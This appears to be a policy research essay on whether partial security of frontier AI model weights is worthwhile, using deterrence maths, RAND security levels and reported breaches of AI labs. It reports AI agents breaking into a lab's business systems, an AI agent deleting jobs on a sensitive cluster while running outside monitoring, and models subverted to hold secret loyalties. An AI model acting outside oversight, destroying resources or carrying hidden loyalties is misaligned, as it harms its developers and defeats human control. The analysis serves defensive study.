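pG > c + xL

where G is what the attacker gains from the weights compared with its best alternative, c is the cost of the operation, x is the chance of exposure and L is the damage that exposure would do.

Suppose a copy of a model is worth $500 million to a state, the operation to steal it costs $100 million, and there is a 50 per cent chance of an exposure that would do $200 million of damage. The attack is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. A company that cuts that chance to 35 per cent prevents the theft, even though about one attempt in three would have succeeded. If the copy is worth $5 billion, the company has to get the chance below 4 per cent. Security well short of full protection can therefore deter an attack,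 but the protection needed rises with the value of the model.

In the Taipei Times (2019), the political scientist Joseph Nye made a similar point about cyberattacks in general. He accepted that a major military or intelligence agency can probably get through most defences given enough time, but thought that good defence combined with a threat of punishment could still affect whether it thinks an attack is worthwhile. He added that economic ties may restrain a state like China, which would suffer from damaging them, but probably have little effect on North Korea.

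The gain from stealing a model can't be larger than the cost of getting an equally useful one another way. That cost has risen sharply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A thief would not save all of this, since much of it presumably pays for serving customers, and a thief would also need chips. Still, an operation with RAND's top budget of $1 billion would have cost far more than training GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million, but it would cost far less than a leading company now spends in one quarter.

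An attacker could also wait for freely downloadable models to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January. A thief may therefore gain only a few months by stealing a closed model that the company has already released, but could gain much more from one that it uses only in-house.

An attack may cost less than it appears to. RAND points out that states build up tools and access they can reuse, so one more operation costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A defence that would cost $10 million to break from scratch might cost little to break for an agency that already has the tools and access it needs.

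Banerjee notes that a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen a leading American model, and that a developer could identify a stolen model if the thief offered it to the public. For example, the developer could train the model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. This would not help against a state that kept the model to itself and used it for research, which is also the use from which it would gain the most. The threat of exposure is therefore a more promising deterrent for ordinary released models than for the models that worry advocates of SL5.

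RAND's scores already account for some of an attacker's reluctance, because the experts had to judge whether the attacker would be willing to use a given route, considering its costs and risks, as well as whether it could. Subtracting more from a low score for deterrence may count the same reluctance twice.

### An unknown threshold

Even if there is a sharp threshold, nobody knows where it is. RAND's experts agreed on what belongs on the SL3 list except for details, but some thought those measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

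At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most, so a company that can implement only half of the SL4 list gets little guidance about which half to choose.

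This uncertainty makes the expected benefit of security smoother than the actual benefit. Suppose that protection against a given state is all or nothing, and that four cases are equally likely: the SL3 measures are enough, the SL4 measures are needed, the SL5 measures are needed, or nothing will ever be enough. A company then has a 25 per cent chance of being safe at SL3, 50 per cent at SL4 and 75 per cent at SL5. Each level adds the same expected benefit, although in each case the actual benefit comes all at once or never.

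In general, the expected benefit at a given level equals the probability that the threshold lies at or below it, so the shape of the curve depends on where a person thinks the threshold lies. The second column of figures is for someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that the threshold is at SL3, 15 per cent at SL4 and 60 per cent at SL5, and a 20 per cent chance that it is never reached.

| Measures in place | Chance of being safe, equal odds | Chance of being safe, threshold probably at SL5 |
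|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0% | 0% |
| SL3 | 25% | 5% |
| SL4 | 50% | 20% |
| SL5 | 75% | 80% |

With the second set of beliefs, three quarters of the achievable benefit comes from the last step, which is roughly Stein-Perlman's view. Uncertainty smooths the curve only if it is spread widely. The experts RAND interviewed held very different views, but RAND did not publish how many held each one, so equal odds are only an illustration.

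The argument also applies when a company is uncertain how much the attacker will spend. A company that knew a state would spend exactly $300 million might gain almost nothing from a defence that fails at $200 million. In practice it does not know whether the state will spend $10 million or $1 billion, so a stronger defence has some chance of stopping an attack that a weaker one would not.

### Levels as probabilities over time

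RAND defines its security levels with phrases like "can likely thwart", so a company can't tell whether it has reached one. Two attempts to be more precise give a probability and a period. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, defines each security level for weights as a 95 per cent chance of resisting an attempt by an operation of the matching class to steal them in under two months. The other standard, from the exchange about Anthropic's safety plans, is 80 to 90 per cent over two years.

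The 95 per cent standard over two months is probably looser than the 80 to 90 per cent standard over two years, despite its higher percentage. If a company has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each two-month period, and the periods are independent, it has only a 54 per cent chance of surviving all 12 periods in two years. To have an 80 to 90 per cent chance over two years, it would need about a 98 to 99 per cent chance in each period. The gap between the two standards is smaller if the risk in different periods comes from the same hidden weakness. Two months is also short compared with the strongest operations RAND describes, which can last for several years.

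In that exchange, the sceptic first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals of any kind, on a par with its own survival. The advocate of "state-proof" security explained that he meant one of its three most important cyber operations that year, as in RAND's OC5, and added that a company might soon need to resist an even larger effort. This did not change the sceptic's answer. The sceptic argued that RAND's list leaves out several standard spying techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation and supplier restrictions it does include. The sceptic preferred to work on limiting the damage after a theft.

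The security professionals whom Dean polled anonymously at workshops were also pessimistic, with a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. But neither the poll nor the sceptic's argument shows that weaker protection is worthless. If an 80 per cent chance of keeping the weights for two years is unachievable, every defence against the strongest states is partial, and the choice is between better and worse odds. A company with a 40 per cent chance would fall far short of the advocate's standard but would still be much better off than one with a 5 per cent chance.

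## What reviews, breaches and thefts show so far

The leading AI companies are well short of the top of RAND's scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

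Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since much of SL3 concerns internal matters such as which employees can copy the weights. But reviewers who can't see inside a company can miss weaknesses as well as strengths, and Anthropic itself largely agrees with the reviews about states. A security writer's commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's protections are meant for cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, not for sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer meets the higher standard of protecting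 against those attackers.

The same commentary lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights, including two-person approval for access and a limit on outgoing bandwidth. RAND asks for such a limit only at SL4, so a company rated at about SL3 may already have some version of an SL4 measure. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

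An earlier assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of the companies at SL2 to SL3. The security record of model weights so far therefore comes from companies at roughly those levels. It can help show whether SL3 is worth anything, but not whether protection rises sharply at SL5, because no AI company has reached SL5.

### Break-ins by two small firms

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents went through software that Anthropic buys from other companies (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral saw meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems,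 including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the model weights.

Anthropic said that Cathedral, which claims to have breached Anthropic's internal systems in 12 hours, had first spent several days attacking the company's own software without success, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem, that outside software creates the same risk for companies everywhere, and that Anthropic could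 have managed it better.

Both sides have an interest in how the story is told, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. But they agree on the main point, that a small firm got into the business systems and did not get the weights.

OpenAI had a similar experience in July, when researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into employee accounts and code. The three researchers used Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

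A break-in by a small firm sets a minimum for what a state could do. If a few people with AI agents can read a company's internal chats, an intelligence service with a hundred staff and a year to work can presumably read them too. The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether that service could go on to take the weights, which sit behind other barriers. It also doesn't prove that a company has fallen below SL3, since RAND's levels describe the protection of weights rather than of salary records. How much the break-in matters for the security of the weights depends on whether the systems the intruder entered lead to more sensitive ones.

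A state could learn algorithmic insights from a lab's internal chats. Salary records and job offers would help its recruiters decide which employees to approach, so a breach of the personnel system may make a later theft through an insider more likely.

Cathedral did not take the weights, but this is weak evidence that it could not have. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good practice in security research requires. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the programme's rules, but even a careless tester has strong reasons not to steal a company's most valuable asset. Nobody outside the two firms knows how far Cathedral's agents could have gone. The days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence that the defences had some effect, because Cathedral was trying to get in and had no reason to hold back.

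The same-day response is also mildly encouraging. It came too late to protect the salary records, which are small and quick to copy, but a response that fast might prevent the theft of a much larger file of weights if an output limit makes copying it take days.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2024 report, which mentions models that had already leaked.

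Separating leaks from break-ins resolves most of the conflict. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had handed over the weights, and a recipient passed them on. Neither leak provides much evidence about how well a company can guard a model that it keeps to itself.

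A clearer case of weight theft dates from October 2022, when an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images. The files that then circulated online included its image model. Given this theft, the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds only if it refers to the most advanced models, whose developers have stronger defences and which a state has more reason to attack.

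The incidents at Anthropic in 2026 did not involve weights either. In April the company learned that contractors at its data-labeling firms had obtained a digital key and were using models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or customer data. The contractors still gained unauthorized use of a powerful model, which is part of what a thief would want. Anthropic could end their access once it found out, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

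The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved trade secrets instead of weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Over about a year he took thousands of pages on the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Meanwhile he joined one Chinese technology company in a senior role and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

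The espionage convictions mean the jury believed Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. They don't show that the government sent him, and the prosecution described him as an entrepreneur courting Chinese state support rather than an agent planted by an intelligence service. In RAND's terms, he was the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, and he succeeded at a company with one of the largest security operations in the industry. That is discouraging for partial security, but Ding took documents that employees needed for their work, and a company can restrict access to its weights more tightly than to its engineering notes.

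### Why no theft has surfaced

No theft of a leading company's weights has become public, and there are at least three possible reasons. Partial security may have worked, in which case the threshold claim is wrong about the attackers the companies have faced. States may not yet have made a serious attempt, which would leave the claim untested. Or someone may have stolen weights without the public finding out. If a state did, the claim would be much more plausible, at least for protection at SL3.

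How much the silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Let s be the probability, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, and let d be the chance that a theft would by now be public knowledge. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to

s(1 − d) / (1 − sd)

Suppose that s, the probability of a theft before considering the absence of public reports, is 50 per cent. If nine in ten thefts would become public, that absence lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If only one in ten would, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent, so the absence of reports is very weak evidence against a theft.

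The first figure may be roughly right for criminals. Gangs make money from stolen data by demanding a ransom or selling it, and both tend to attract attention, so the absence of any known case is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen the most advanced models. This may be partly because a stolen model is awkward to sell and expensive to run. But criminals have robbed many companies with weaker defences, so AI companies' security has probably helped too.

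The second figure seems closer to the truth for states. A state that wanted a model for its own research would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and RAND's experts said that most state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known incidents at AI companies also suggest that thefts can go unnoticed for a long time.

| Incident | What someone reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
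| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal messages about its technology | The press reported it in 2024, more than a year later |
| Google, 2022–23 | Thousands of pages of trade secrets | Google found the copying about 19 months after it began |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Use of models by contractors | An outsider tipped off the company after several weeks |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT systems | Monitoring flagged some activity, and Cathedral reported the rest |

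*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the OpenAI breach as an example of earlier lapses. The case also shows that a company may not announce a breach it knows about, since OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. The delay at Google is more worrying because Ding was an employee acting alone, without the tools a state has for hiding its activity.

Monitoring has gaps even near highly sensitive equipment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent was running outside the company's monitoring, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. An attacker who only copied files would not leave that sign.

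*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build superintelligent AI securely, claims that gaps in the companies' digital and physical security would let a competent adversary in easily. If so, an undetected theft is quite possible, but the gaps are not evidence that one has happened. The models Chinese developers release have usually been some months behind the best American ones, which is a little evidence that these developers don't have a steady supply of stolen American models. This evidence is weak, because a state could keep stolen models for its own use, and a shortage of chips could hold Chinese developers back even if they had stolen weights.

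It is also plausible that no state has tried very hard. Free models were only a few months behind, and a rival could copy some of a leading model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. States are still interested in the companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider sells protection against such spying, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But a state can spy on a company constantly without making its model weights a top priority.

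The incentive to steal AI models is growing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, defences against other kinds of misuse, such as stricter customer checks and measures that make distillation harder, make theft more attractive. The companies' discoveries are also becoming more valuable. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent unpublished findings by AI companies threaten widely used encryption. A state that didn't try to steal a chatbot in 2024 might try hard to steal a model that can make such discoveries. So if the companies have been safe because nobody tried, they can't expect to stay safe.

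Security can deter attacks as well as defeat them, so successful security and lack of effort overlap as explanations. No observer could distinguish an agency deterred by the defences from one that was never interested, because neither leaves any trace.

The evidence suggests that security around SL3 gives real protection against outside criminals, though Ding's case is a warning about insiders. It supports few conclusions about the strongest states. The companies have no known losses to a state, but that is almost as consistent with SL3 deterring most attempts as with Beijing already having a copy.

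### Older targets that fell and held

States were attacking valuable targets long before AI companies had anything worth stealing, and pessimists often cite three attacks that succeeded. In 2014 and 2015, intruders whom American officials linked to China took the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. In 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter jet. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no connection to the internet. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

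Only Natanz is a useful test of strong defences. The personnel office breach shows that an important target with weak protection is vulnerable, which nobody disputes. The office held extremely valuable files, but its inspector general had complained about its security for years, and in 2014 its staff expelled one intruder while another remained in the network.

The F-35 programme fits the economics of the weakest link because it had more than a thousand suppliers. In 2016 somebody stole about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35, from an Australian engineering firm with around 50 employees, only one of them in IT. The strength of the main contractor's defences made no difference to that theft.

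Natanz was isolated, but attackers could still sabotage it because people and equipment had to go in and out. They only had to get a small program in, though, whereas a thief also has to get a very large file out.

Security appears to have worked for two kinds of target. No one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, and no major certificate authority has reported the theft of a root key. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and each authority's root key is the secret number that all its certificates ultimately depend on. They keep these keys offline in special hardware inside guarded rooms, and several people have to be present to use one.

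Model weights are more like nuclear weapon designs than nuclear weapons, because a design can be copied without its owner noticing that anything is missing. The wartime American bomb project was among the most secret in the world, but an insider, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed plans from Los Alamos to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design.

Root keys are closer to weights, since both are files a thief could copy. But hardly anyone needs a root key in a given month, and it can be used without leaving its hardware. Weights have to be in the memory of thousands of chips all day, and researchers want to change them.

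| Target | Can a thief copy it? | Who needs regular access | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personnel files | Yes | Staff and contractors | Theft |
| F-35 designs | Yes | More than a thousand suppliers | Theft of part |
| Natanz | Not needed for sabotage | Plant staff and contractors | Sabotage |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Small vetted teams | No known theft |
| Nuclear weapon designs | Yes | Scientists and engineers | Theft |
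| Root keys | Yes, if they leave the hardware | A few people, rarely | No known theft from a major authority |
| Advanced model weights | Yes | Many servers constantly, and researchers | No confirmed theft as of December 2025 |

The targets that stayed secure either can't be copied or are needed by very few people. Model weights look more like the targets that were compromised, because they can be copied and more than a few people need them. A company can limit which people and systems can reach the weights, but only up to a point if it wants to keep doing research.

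Protecting keys or model weights from theft may not be enough either. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. The intruder did not have to steal any keys to do this. Similarly, Anthropic's contractors used a model without ever having its weights.

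A 2023 theft from Microsoft is perhaps the most relevant to an AI company, because Microsoft is a rich technology firm with extensive security expertise. Hackers whom the US government linked to China obtained a key that let them read the email of more than 500 people, including senior American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and a government review the following year found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. An output limit would not have helped, because the key was tiny.

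These cases can't give us a success rate, because people remember them for being spectacular and the public rarely hears about attacks that fail. Suppose that states attacked 100 well-guarded targets and succeeded against 20. If five of the thefts became public and none of the 80 failures did, every known attack would be a success, even though the defences had worked four times out of five. Known cases can also understate how vulnerable targets are. An agency that had copied a root key would use it sparingly, and a target may have avoided theft only because nobody competent attacked it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of an American nuclear site at Oak Ridge and reached the outside wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium. They didn't try to steal the uranium because they had come to protest.

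This problem is smaller when comparing differences within a single case, since the same attacker faced both the stronger and the weaker protection. Former officials told the Wall Street Journal that the spies who took the F-35 data had not reached the most sensitive information, which was on computers with no internet connection. The spies took terabytes of data from a programme that was far from secure as a whole, but isolating part of it seems to have protected that part.

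## What a lab gains if only the strongest states can rob it

Dan Braun, who warned how much state-proof security would slow research, argues that a lab's security at SL3 or SL4 still matters even if any of the strongest states could steal its weights by trying hard enough. Governments with the best intelligence services don't want terrorists to have the most powerful AI either. A state that stole a model would probably use it and try to stop its own adversaries from stealing it. It might share the model with allies, but there would be some hope that the model didn't spread widely or quickly. So anyone who thinks it might matter how many parties, or which ones, hold the model should want fewer parties to be able to steal it. Braun adds that fewer parties would also be able to tamper with it.

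Anthropic has deliberately adopted partial security, with protections that are not meant to stop sophisticated states. In 2025 it said it had put in place a standard that also does not aim to stop about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety plans, quotes the standard. The benefit of this approach depends on how much of the harm would come from the attackers it keeps out.

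### Harm by class of attacker

The total can be written as a sum over classes of attacker:

expected harm = Σ P_k × D_k

Here P_k is the chance that class k steals the model, and D_k is the expected harm if that class has it. Security against theft works by lowering P_k.

We assume that criminals and terrorists, lesser state operations, and top states would all rob an unprotected lab, that SL3 stops only the criminals and terrorists, that SL4 also stops the lesser state operations, and that SL5 stops all three. The table compares two invented ways of dividing the harm among these three classes, one for someone who mainly fears misuse by many people and the other for someone who mainly fears a race with one rival state.

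| | Fear of misuse | Fear of a race |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from criminals and terrorists | 40% | 5% |
| Harm from lesser state operations | 30% | 10% |
| Harm from top states | 30% | 85% |
| **Harm removed at SL3** | 40% | 5% |
| **Harm removed at SL4** | 70% | 15% |
| **Harm removed at SL5** | 100% | 100% |

With the misuse shares, each level removes another 30 or 40 per cent of the harm, so the benefit grows fairly steadily. With the race shares, the last step removes 85 per cent, which is close to a threshold. The assumptions about computer security are the same in both columns, so two people who agree about what each level stops can still disagree about whether SL4 is worth having.

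Anyone who accepts Stein-Perlman's argument about losing the lead will choose something like the race shares. Banerjee leans the same way. He would not be concerned about weak groups even if AI made hacking easy enough for them to steal weights, because state thieves would be "worse and scarier".

The race column probably understates the benefit of SL4, though. The top powers can mount only a handful of OC5 operations a year. A state that could once have stolen the weights with a standard operation would have to choose them over other targets for one of those few. If there is an even chance that it won't, SL4 also removes half of the harm from top states. The total reduction in harm then rises from 15 to 57.5 per cent with the race shares, and from 70 to 85 per cent with the misuse shares. A figure as low as 15 per cent requires near certainty that a top state will give this theft top priority,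 which is more plausible for a model that greatly speeds up AI research than for an ordinary chatbot.

The calculation also assumes that the harm one thief does doesn't depend on who else has the model. That is roughly true of misuse, because each extra holder adds another chance of it. If each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 2 per cent with one holder, 10 per cent with five and 64 per cent with 50. A lab that loses its model to one state but keeps out 49 other thieves has therefore avoided most of the risk.

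In a race, however, a second theft matters less, because the developer has already lost much of its lead once a well-equipped rival has the model. Anyone who uses the race shares should therefore count only the harm that less capable thieves would add to the harm from the top state's copy.

### How dangerous each holder would be

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives reasons for a low estimate of the harm from misuse. It is about models whose weights anyone can download, but most of the reasoning also applies to stolen ones. The essay predicts that criminals would use such models to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and that governments would then crack down. Bioterrorism is scarier, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. AI would also make such attacks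 twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first as a warning.

The essay concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while it would still be small. A crackdown would also do nothing about copies that criminals already had.

People also disagree about how much computing power a thief needs. In an online discussion of model theft, one commenter argued that a small group with stolen weights isn't very dangerous, because dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Another replied that someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon needs the model only briefly. At least for hacking, the cost figures support the reply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attack on a simulated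 network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

The commenter who doubted the danger from small groups also doubted that a race would get worse if a rival state had the model. A government that can't see how far ahead its opponent is may assume the worst and hurry. Perhaps it would be safest if the major powers could all use one another's models. If so, theft by top states might do almost no harm or even be beneficial, and SL4 would be as good as SL5 or better.

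The reply was that inspecting a rival's nuclear weapons doesn't give the inspector any weapons, whereas a stolen model can speed up the thief's own research. This seriously weakens the comparison, and the problem gets worse as models do more of the research. A government could instead let its rival use a model under supervision, but the rival would struggle to confirm that it was the government's strongest model.

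### When the thief loses the model too

Braun's argument relies on the thief keeping the model to itself, but intelligence agencies have a poor record of guarding their own hacking tools, which are among their most sensitive possessions.

In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. An internal task force called the leak the largest data loss in the agency's history, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The Washington Examiner's *Fixation on cyber weapons left CIA hackers vulnerable to leaks* reports that the unit that built the tools had prioritized making new ones over securing its own systems, and that the task force described its security as "woefully lax".

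The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a similar loss. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's tools in 2017, including one called EternalBlue, according to The Soufan Center's *When Cyberweapons Escape* (2019). Somebody then used the leaked material in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that North Korea was the suspect in the WannaCry attack, and thought it probably couldn't have hacked the NSA itself. If both judgements are right, a weaker state got a weapon that it couldn't have stolen from the NSA.

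Schneier also concluded that the Shadow Brokers were probably working for a state, since few others could have stolen from the NSA and ordinary criminals would have used the tools themselves. This is evidence against the idea that states keep what they steal, but a state has less reason to publish stolen weights than stolen hacking tools. Publishing a rival's tools helps everyone fix the flaws they exploit, which makes the tools less useful to the rival, whereas publishing weights would give the state's own enemies a model they could use.

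A state may also pass on stolen technology because it wants something in return, so one theft can supply several governments. In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan stole a centrifuge design from URENCO, the European uranium company where he worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* describes how blueprints for Pakistani centrifuges based on that design later went to North Korea in exchange for missile technology. Experts said Libya was buying centrifuges too.

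That took decades, but software can spread much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of 23 iPhone exploits, which are programs that use security flaws. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using some of them. By that summer, a suspected Russian spying group was using the same set against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites. Nobody outside the exploit trade seems to know how the set got from one group to the next. The mobile security company iVerify called this the first observed mass attack on iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

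Stolen weights should be less likely to leak than hacking tools. They are much larger, they need expensive chips, and a state can use them without moving them out of its own data centre. Each time somebody uses a hacking tool, it ends up on the victim's device, where others can find and copy it. But a stolen model's abilities could spread even if its weights didn't. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with their government's awareness, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some of these companies publish their weights, so if Beijing gave them a stolen model to learn from, its abilities could soon be free to everyone.

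Suppose each state that steals the model has a 30 per cent chance of letting it reach everyone else. At SL4, one top state holds a copy, so with the misuse shares from the harm sum, the harm removed falls from 70 to 49 per cent. If four lesser states also hold copies at SL3, the chance that at least one of the five leaks the model is 83 per cent, and the harm removed falls from 40 to about 7 per cent. Onward leakage makes partial security less valuable, but it is also a reason to go beyond SL3, because fewer states could leak the model at SL4.

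Some weak attackers might spread a stolen model more widely than a state would. Banerjee mentions hacktivists who might put one online because they believe AI should be free, but considers this very unlikely. A state has diplomatic reasons to keep a theft quiet. A lab that stops the hacktivists prevents a theft that would have given the model to every other class of attacker at once.

### What a delay is worth

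A lab gains something by delaying the theft of its weights, even if they are eventually stolen. Delaying criminals stops being useful roughly when an equally good open-weight model appears, because after that nobody needs to steal the closed one.

AISI put open models' lag behind the leading closed models in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

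Suppose that an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months, and that until then criminals with a stolen model would do 10 units of harm a month. They would do 50 units if they stole the model after one month, but only 20 if better security delayed them until the end of the fourth month, and none if it delayed them for all six. Delay therefore reduces harm continuously, but only up to six months. Because open-weight models limit the benefit of keeping weaker actors out, they reduce the misuse shares in the table above and make the overall return to security look more like a threshold.

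Open-weight models shrink this gain much less for a model that the lab uses only in-house, because the published gaps between closed and open-weight models start at the closed model's release. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The value of the months gained depends on how people use them. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. But finding and fixing flaws isn't enough if users get the fixes late. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them.

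A delay could matter even more in a race. A commenter in the same online discussion imagined a company with an AI that can do 90 per cent of the work of AI research. Working at full speed, the company could use it to build a superintelligent system in eight months. A rival state has a fifth of the computing power and would need at least 12 months to build a similar AI itself. The company fears that the rival could reach superintelligence as little as five months after getting such an AI. The table extends the example to thefts at different dates.

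| When the rival gets the weights | Earliest the rival could finish | Time the company can spare |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 months | None |
| After 3 months | 8 months | None |
| After 6 months | 11 months | 3 months |
| After 9 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Never, so it builds its own after 12 months | 17 months | 9 months |

With these figures, the first three months of delay leave the company no time to slow down. Each further month gives it one month for safety work or negotiation, until the rival would have built its own system anyway. So partial security can require a small minimum delay before it helps, even when most of the benefit grows gradually, and that minimum is well short of stopping the theft.

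The commenter assumed that the company would use the extra time to be careful. A company that races ahead regardless of its lead gains no safety from the delay. It may still gain commercially, and its government may prefer that it finish first, but these are not the benefits that advocates of a "healthy lead" have in mind.

### Knowing that a theft has happened

Better security also makes a lab more likely to notice a theft it fails to prevent. The CIA learned of its loss because WikiLeaks published the tools. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken them and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

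An attacker who has to pass more layers has more chances to set off an alarm. If each layer independently gives the lab a 20 per cent chance of noticing, the overall chance is 36 per cent with two layers, 59 per cent with four and 83 per cent with eight. The strongest states are careful, so the real figures for them would be lower. But extra layers can still help a lab detect attackers who always get through.

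A lab that notices the theft can't take the copy back, but it can stop making plans that depend on a lead it has lost, close the route the thief used before the next model is ready, and tell its government, which may be able to punish the thief. Knowing about the theft could also do harm. In the commenter's example, the company rushes because it knows that its rival has the weights. If it hadn't known, it might have spent longer on safety, but it would also have risked losing the race without realising it was in one.

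### Tampering with a model instead of stealing it

An attacker may be able to do great damage without copying anything. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it act for the attacker. A subverted model might add security flaws to the software it writes for the American government and behave normally for everyone else. A more capable one might have a secret loyalty, meaning it looks for ways to advance the attacker's interests without further instructions. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has defined security levels for tampering like those RAND has defined for the theft of weights.

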